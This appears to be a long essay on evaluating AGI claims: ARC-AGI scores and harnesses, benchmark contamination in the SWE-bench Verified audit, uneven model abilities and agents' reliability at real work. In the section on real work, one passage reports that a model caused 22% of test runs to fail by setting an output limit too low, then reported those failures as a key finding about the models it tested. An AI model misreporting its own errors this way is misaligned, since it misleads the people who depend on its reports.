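Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, accuses today's sceptics of playing a "neverending shell game" in which they say nobody ever doubted that AI could manage its latest achievement, although they doubted it themselves, and promise to reconsider after the next one. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved the Millennium Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. When a later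 post of his announced that *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, some readers missed the joke and thought he was belittling the models.

The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro makes a related accusation in *The Mimicry Trap*, comparing some critics of AI to Thomas Jefferson, who dismissed the poems of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston, as imitation. Gilestro stresses that the two cases are not morally comparable, but argues that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind because Jefferson had already decided what an African woman could be. Vannacci's demand for behaviour that a machine's mechanism cannot explain has the same fault.

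Gilestro is less convincing about contamination, where test problems or their answers were in a model's training data. He replies that nobody discounts an expert's knowledge because it came from books. But we do discount an exam result if the candidate saw the answers beforehand, and it is fair to treat a model the same way. This worry doesn't arise for the Riemann hypothesis, because there was no known proof for the model to copy.

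It is reasonable to abandon a test when a machine passes it without the ability the test was supposed to reveal. Hofstadter did this openly in 1996. After Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, he said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it did not. He had expected a champion program to be generally intelligent, and Deep Blue plainly wasn't. Researchers had a similar reason to distrust Levesque's paired sentences once they found accidental clues in the wording.

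Critics move the goalposts if they ask for something else once a machine shows the ability they asked about. Landgrebe and Smith come close to this. In 2022 they thought nobody could train a network to handle whole conversations, and they now say the models that do so handle mostly syntax.

Marcus dismissed a forecast of rapid progress in mathematics that came true. He now emphasises human guidance and automatic checking, though he says he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. But he did not change what he would count as general intelligence. The list of tasks that he and Miles Brundage drew up in 2024 also includes understanding new films and novels, writing legal briefs and producing reliable software.

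### Fixing a test in advance

People had agreed on the world chess championship as a goal decades before Deep Blue, but it was still a poor test of general intelligence, because engineers who know the exact task can build a machine for that task alone. A better test would fix the range of tasks in advance but keep the specific tasks secret until the developers have finished the system.

Suppose critics and supporters agree on 1,000 kinds of task, and an independent judge draws 50 at random. A system that can do 80% of the kinds has about a one in 70,000 chance of passing all 50 (0.8<sup>50</sup>). At 90% the chance is about one in 200, and at 99% it is about 61%. A perfect score would be strong evidence of breadth across the whole list, which proving a single theorem cannot provide. It would not be evidence of ability on kinds of task missing from the list, so both sides would have to agree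 that the list covers what they mean by general intelligence.

They would also need to agree on how much time, money and human help the system may use, and on who judges the results. The same system would have to attempt every task, and the judge would have to publish failures as well as successes. If the definition includes learning, the system should be able to study each task from the same materials a person would get.

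The agreement between Marcus and Brundage meets some of these conditions. It sets a pass mark and a deadline at the end of 2027, and both men bet money on the result. But developers have known the tasks since 2024, and success at some tasks, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, depends heavily on the judge's taste.

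## Evidence from unfamiliar problems

If general intelligence includes coping with unfamiliar problems, testing it requires problems that neither the machine nor its developers have seen. François Chollet has been designing such problems since 2019. The Decoder reports that he compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. The ARC Prize Foundation now publishes his ARC-AGI tests.

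### From coloured grids to games without instructions

In one public puzzle from the first version, the solver sees a few pairs of grids. The first grid in each pair has green lines on a black background. The second has the same lines, but every black area they completely enclose has turned yellow. The solver then gets a new grid and has to colour it correctly, cell by cell. Nobody states the rule, and the next puzzle has a different one.

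The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people solve a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 in about 30 seconds on average. The best program of 2020, which searched through combinations of hand-written operations, solved about 20% of the puzzles. In December 2024 a preview of o3, one of OpenAI's first models that reasoned at length, scored more than 75%, according to The Decoder.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder to work out. A puzzle might include a small legend that assigns one colour to shapes with one hole and another to shapes with two. Some puzzles require several steps, each depending on the one before. People need about five minutes per puzzle.

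ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and doesn't know the goal. A player might discover that one key moves a small square, that stepping on a certain tile rotates a shape elsewhere, and that the level ends when the shape matches a pattern in the corner. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures so that outside knowledge would help little.

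The score depends on how many actions the machine takes compared with a typical person who finished the level. If the person took 10 actions and the machine takes 20, the machine scores (10/20)<sup>2</sup>, or 25%, for that level. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A machine that plays the first three levels as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores 40%, while one that finishes all five with twice as many actions as a person scores 25%.

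The foundation says people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. This doesn't imply that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### How the scores rose

The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* and the foundation's reports with the o3 score from Chollet and colleagues' 2025 paper *ARC-AGI-2*. The two standard-harness scores for November come from Mowshowitz.

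| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

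Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models that the foundation tested when it launched ARC-AGI-3, but its score was below 1%. Finishing only the first level of a five-level game at a human pace earns 6.7% for that game, so the models rarely managed even that. Six months later, Astra finished nearly all of the benchmark.

GPT-5.6 Sol could solve most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but did badly at the games, partly because the games require exploration, which the puzzles do not, and partly because of the harness.

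### What the two harnesses measure

In July 2026 OpenAI examined why its model had done so badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold about 40 screens at most.

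OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses the same set-up for every company's official scores to keep comparisons fair.

Since September the foundation has published results for both arrangements. With the standard harness, a model keeps only what it writes in its notes. The adapted harness, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness with maximum reasoning, and 96.7% on the adapted harness even at the setting with no extra reasoning.

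TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement. But TNW's headline goes too far, because the adapted harness contains no knowledge of the games. It helps the model remember its own thoughts, and the people who took the test also remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. The adapted harness is therefore fairer for comparing a model with people. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, and its scores depend partly on how well a model takes notes. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness too.

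Some harnesses also contain strategies that people worked out for this kind of game, so part of the score reflects the designers' work. A Duke University harness developed on three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game. On a further game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

Astra also needed less experience than people to learn the games. With the adapted harness and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient learners even after machines could finish the games. However, Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game solved.

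### What ARC Prize and Chollet conclude

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but not proof of AGI. When it launched the test, it said that even a perfect score would not be proof. The test's games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most real situations. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the foundation with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Chollet reviewed the announcement before publication. The foundation follows his approach by defining AGI as the ability to learn everything people can learn, just as efficiently. The games test a small part of this ability. The score reflects how much experience a player needs during the game but, unlike Chollet's formula for intelligence, does not account for the knowledge the player brings to it.

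In April 2026 Chollet and his colleagues argued in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper that models, unlike people, reason well only in subjects that their training covers thoroughly and where answers can be checked exactly. Astra's success is hard to reconcile with that view if the games were new to it, but easier to explain if it had practised on many similar games.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination is a more direct form of preparation, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a clear case. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real, publicly available Python programs. A model reads a description of a fault and tries to repair the code, which must then pass tests that the model can't see.

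OpenAI had experienced engineers re-examine 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests were too narrow. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. Other tests were too broad, such as one that checked for repairs to three faults when the description covered only one.

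The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model found difficult. But a model that failed the 82 flawed problems and solved the rest of the 500 would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Most of the remaining room for improvement was therefore on problems that a good programmer might fail.

These flaws also helped reveal contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had information about the setting from a later release of the software. When OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only a problem's identification number, the model reproduced details of the description and the exact repair. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from another repair.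 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

Landgrebe and Smith use this audit to dispute evidence from benchmarks in general. They point out that leading models scored only about 23% on a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, when it came out, while similar models scored over 70% on the older one, though they concede that the new problems are also harder. They also cite Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous answers. Some companies privately tried many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

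This is a good reason to distrust small improvements on public tests. But after conceding that not every high score is contaminated, Landgrebe and Smith attribute models' good results to training data that contain much of the test. A model's memory of some answers can raise its score without explaining all of it. To find out how much it explains, researchers need tests whose answers no model could have remembered.

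### Does the objection apply to hidden tests?

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The foundation uses half of the hidden games to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. It keeps the other half for a competition in which programs run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning program scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 in results released on 4 December. In the separate ARC-AGI-2 contest, the best entry solved 91.25% of the hidden puzzles, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. Memorised answers cannot plausibly explain these results.

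The flaws in SWE-bench's tests are also less of a worry with these games. At least two people have finished each game, so none is impossible, and the game itself determines whether a player has won.

But hiding the problems does not stop developers from training models on similar ones. They can have a model generate puzzles in the style of ARC, solve them and check its answers, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, little in the hidden set could still be unfamiliar. Chollet and his colleagues believe that this happened with the first two versions of ARC, whether or not anyone intended it. They cite a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 "green" and the number 6 "magenta". Those are the colours ARC uses, but the prompt had contained only numbers. This shows that the model had learned ARC's format well, but not that it had seen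 the hidden puzzles.

A high score on the older puzzles may not require much generality. Networks with only seven million parameters and no pretraining cannot hold a conversation or do a job, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, reports that they achieved competitive results.

The foundation tried to make practice less useful for ARC-AGI-3 by making the hidden games unlike the public ones. It also compared the games with one another. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate programs. ARC Prize notes that one competitor found results on the public games to be a poor guide to results on the hidden ones, which suggests that the two sets do differ. Even so, developers have had the public games since March 2026 and can make as many similar games as they want.

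Machines now do well on the hidden games, which are close to the kind of test that Landgrebe and Smith expected machines to fail. But Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the games, like mathematics, have fixed rules.

### Telling learning from preparation

The difference between Astra's two scores is itself evidence that it learned as it played and used what it learned. Its parameters, and therefore its preparation, were the same on both harnesses. The adapted harness only let it keep more of what it had worked out during the game, and its score rose by more than a third of the scale.

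Astra's working methods support this. In one maze game, using a harness that let it run code, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around. It then wrote others to deal with guards and moving patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. A player that already knew the solution would not need these programs.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a similar system that uses an open model. The system tests guesses about a game by taking a few actions at a time. It records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, and its parameters do not change in response to the test games. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. But Frieder had designed the system for these tests and used further training for one of the entries in each contest, so the score reflects both learning and preparation.

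What remains unclear is how far this ability extends beyond games of this kind. A model might learn new grid games quickly because it has practised learning thousands of others. Several experiments could help to find out:

- **Use models that could not have practised.** Researchers could take a model whose training ended before anyone outside the foundation had seen the games, and give it a harness that preserves its reasoning. If it did about as well as newer models, practice on lookalikes would not be the main explanation.
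- **Change the rules during a game.** Halfway through, two keys could swap functions without warning. A player that learns from what happens should lose a few moves and then adjust, while one that relies on familiar patterns would keep making the same mistakes.
- **Change the format.** *DiG-bench* (2026), a study of games in which players have to discover the rules, imitated the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games using short strings of text. People's advantage in efficiency did not reappear, which suggests that models' early difficulties were partly about seeing and spatial reasoning. The copies were only approximate, and five games are few. If a model did well on grids but badly on equivalent games in sound or text, that would point to preparation for grids.
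- **Test what lasts.** Half of all human attempts at the ARC-AGI-3 games took less than eight minutes. A longer test could measure whether playing nine games makes a model better at the tenth, and whether it still has the skill a month later when the original conversation is no longer available.

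## Evidence from real work and uneven abilities

A model that learns grid games quickly may still be bad at running a payroll. How well success at one kind of task predicts success at another depends on whether language models have one broad ability or many separate ones. Psychologists had already asked this about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, which he attributed partly to a general factor he called g.

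### One ability or many

Researchers use factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's work, to look for hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. The percentage scores of five models in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, can serve as a small example.

| Model | Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | FrontierCode Main (programming) |
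|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.6 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 53.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.6 | 87.8 | 93.7 | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.0 | 73.2 | 93.7 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.4 | 83.0 | 94.6 | 47.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.4 | 87.8 | 92.6 | 53.5 |

We first calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. It is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. Scientific computing has a correlation of 0.66 with both mathematics and science questions, which have a correlation of 0.50 with each other.

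Suppose that each score depends partly on one common factor and partly on something specific to the test. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.94 for scientific computing and 0.70 for each of the other two fit well, since 0.94 × 0.70 = 0.66 and 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences between models that the factor accounts for, which is 88% in scientific computing and 49% in each of the other two. Programming doesn't fit, because its correlations with the other three tests are 0.26, 0.12 and −0.16.

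Five closely matched models are far too few to support a conclusion. In 2024 the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found strong evidence of a general factor. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on it, though with diminishing returns.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, assumes something similar in its Capabilities Index. The index gives each model a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, chosen so that the gap between the two best predicts the model's score. In 2025 Epoch's Greg Burnham found a second, weaker pattern in the scores that a single capability number misses. It separated models that were good at carrying out tasks as agents from models that were better at mathematics and images. He called it "Claudiness" after the Claude models, which showed it most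 strongly.

*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) shows the same pattern. Astra's overall index was 166, compared with 162 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored a record 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores is larger than its four-point overall lead over Sol.

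A common factor need not come from a common ability. Companies that can afford more computing power also buy more text, programming exercises and mathematics problems, so their models improve at everything at once. Similarly, a rich school may have a better laboratory and a better orchestra than a poor one, but that doesn't make chemistry and music the same skill. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement. Researchers could help settle the question by giving a model extra training in only one subject. If it also improved in unrelated subjects, that would be transfer, which better training data in every subject could not explain.

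A strong common factor also doesn't mean that any particular model is good at everything. If three models scored 90, 95 and 99 at mathematics and 10, 12 and 14 at planning weddings, the two sets of scores would be almost perfectly correlated, even though all three models were bad at planning weddings.

### Jagged profiles

Many researchers call such a profile jagged. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that a person's skill at one thing often predicts their skill at similar things, but that this does not hold for AI. In one of her examples, from researchers at Apple, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant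 remarks like the one about size.

Those models are now old, and this kind of mistake may have become rare, but newer models are still uneven. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite being bad at software engineering. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", which suggests he thinks unevenness is now the main thing separating it from full AGI.

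Defenders of today's models can reply that people's abilities are uneven too, and not only because they study different subjects. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students four cards and a rule such as "If a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other", and asked which cards they had to turn over to check it. Nobody chose correctly. When the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards showed drinks and ages, 73% got it right, although the logic was identical. This closely resembles a model solving a problem in one wording and failing in another.

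So Mitchell overstates the contrast but does identify a practical difference. We have long experience of where people go wrong, so an employer who knows that an accountant can handle a merger rarely needs to check whether she can add up a restaurant bill. A system is also less general, in Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' sense, when it fails on problems easier than those it can solve.

### Performance at work

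Models score lower on benchmarks that imitate office work than on mathematics. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks. Sol had scored 65.7% and 18.1%. The OSWorld figure includes partial credit, so a model could get the same score as Astra by completing about three-quarters of every task without finishing any.

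*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch's staff tested models on their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after being shown many examples of Epoch's style, while a human designer drew a simple one.

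The test is biased towards failure, because Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, after Fable 5.1 became able to do it acceptably most of the time. They disclose this, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If tasks are removed once a machine can do them, the test will keep showing that machines can't do the job, even as less of the job is left for people. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the top two on Epoch's index, and again none met the standard for employees.

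OpenAI has much more data, because its researchers give tasks to agents all day. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents finish without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Type of task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
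| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October 2026) |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | – | 25% (August to October 2026) |

These shares cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI warns that researchers may be choosing differently now than in March. If they now delegate harder tasks, the agents have improved more than the table suggests, but if they have learned which tasks to avoid delegating, the agents have improved less. The standard is also strict in one respect, since an agent that needs a single hint presumably doesn't count as having worked unaided, even though new employees often ask for hints.

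An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if its work is easy to check. If a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, and the agent succeeds 46% of the time, then trying the agent first and redoing its failures by hand takes just under two hours on average. That may be why the median researcher in OpenAI's survey would rather lose 40% of the team's staff than its best coding agents.

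### The price of reliability

When work is hard to check or a single failure is expensive, an agent's reliability matters more than its average performance. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, depends heavily on the chosen rate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports a drop from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%.

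METR fits a curve on which the odds of success are

(H / t)<sup>β</sup>

where t is the time a person would need, H is the 50% horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so Huxiu's figures imply a β of about 0.6. If the same curve held all the way, the model would be 95% reliable only on tasks of about five minutes, and 99% reliable on tasks of about 20 seconds. Nobody should trust the curve that far, but it shows why an agent can complete a day's work and still be unsafe to leave alone with an hour's.

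Horizons measured on real work may be much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated that the best models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks by September. For actual work, he puts the figure at about 12 minutes inside OpenAI, a 133rd as long, and about nine minutes inside Google. OpenAI's published percentages give a similar 80% horizon, about 17 minutes, if we treat its two groups of tasks as three and six hours long and fit the kind of curve METR uses.

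The ratio of 133 is a rough estimate. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from Epoch's index because METR had not measured it directly, and some tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible for anyone. But even if the true ratio is ten times smaller, test tasks would still greatly overstate how long an agent can work dependably in a real organisation.

Running a business for months is a harder test, because early mistakes have consequences later. Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave with little scrutiny and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Many new shops lose money under human managers, so the loss proves little without a similar shop for comparison. The late rent is more revealing, because paying it requires only keeping track of a monthly obligation, not business talent.

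### Checkable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think much of this unevenness reflects a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. Reinforcement learning may explain this gap, since a model can get feedback millions of times on whether its code runs, but very rarely on whether a research question was worth asking.

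Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected them. Good conferences also reject most papers by human researchers, so it would help to know how the same reviewers judged papers by, say, first-year doctoral students.

METR found a similar gap. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range of tasks than METR's original set. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Earlier in November, METR (2026) had called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial advance on verifiable tasks but thought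 it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

However, METR's results are weaker evidence that the gap is growing. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". That is progress on an open-ended task, but nobody has a common scale for comparing it with progress in mathematics. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

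OpenAI's figures also fit the theory imperfectly. Agents had their lowest reported success rate on code that serves models to users, even though this code is fairly easy to check because engineers can measure whether it is correct and fast. They did best at watching a training run for signs of trouble, which takes some judgement. Perhaps the serving code depends on details of OpenAI's systems that no agent had learned. If so, the agents struggled because they were unfamiliar with the systems, not because they lacked judgement, and better notes or continual learning might fix that.

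Quick feedback helps people too, but they can also develop useful judgement about open-ended work from a handful of projects and criticism from a few colleagues. If models need feedback on millions of attempts to develop the same judgement, the gap will persist wherever feedback is scarce, which includes most management and much of science.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, which runs until the end of 2027, covers both kinds of task. The evidence so far varies greatly by task.

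| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check | Close to met. AI systems have done this for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and for VP ≠ VNP |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Met for the small grid games of ARC-AGI-3, which are much simpler than most commercial games |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery with little human help | Arguable. The proof of VP ≠ VNP is the best candidate, if mathematics counts |
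| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who is not an expert | Doubtful, given how reliability falls on long tasks |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Depends on near-perfect reliability |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Depends on near-perfect reliability |
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Needs a test with films newer than the model |
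| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Needs a test with novels newer than the model |
| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book with little human help | Depends on the judges' taste |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay with little human help | Depends on the judges' taste |

Several of these tasks are easy to do once but hard to do reliably. If a legal brief cites 30 cases and each citation has a 99% chance of being genuine, there is only a 74% chance that all of them are. A system that checks its citations against a database can do far better, so the result may depend as much on the software around the model as on the model itself.

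The pass mark is eight of the ten tasks, but three of the ten require work at the level of a Nobel Prize, a Pulitzer or an Oscar. A system that managed all seven of the others would still need one of these to pass, and hardly any human could do that. A pass would therefore be strong evidence of AGI, especially if one system did all eight tasks, but a system could fail and still be as general as any individual person.
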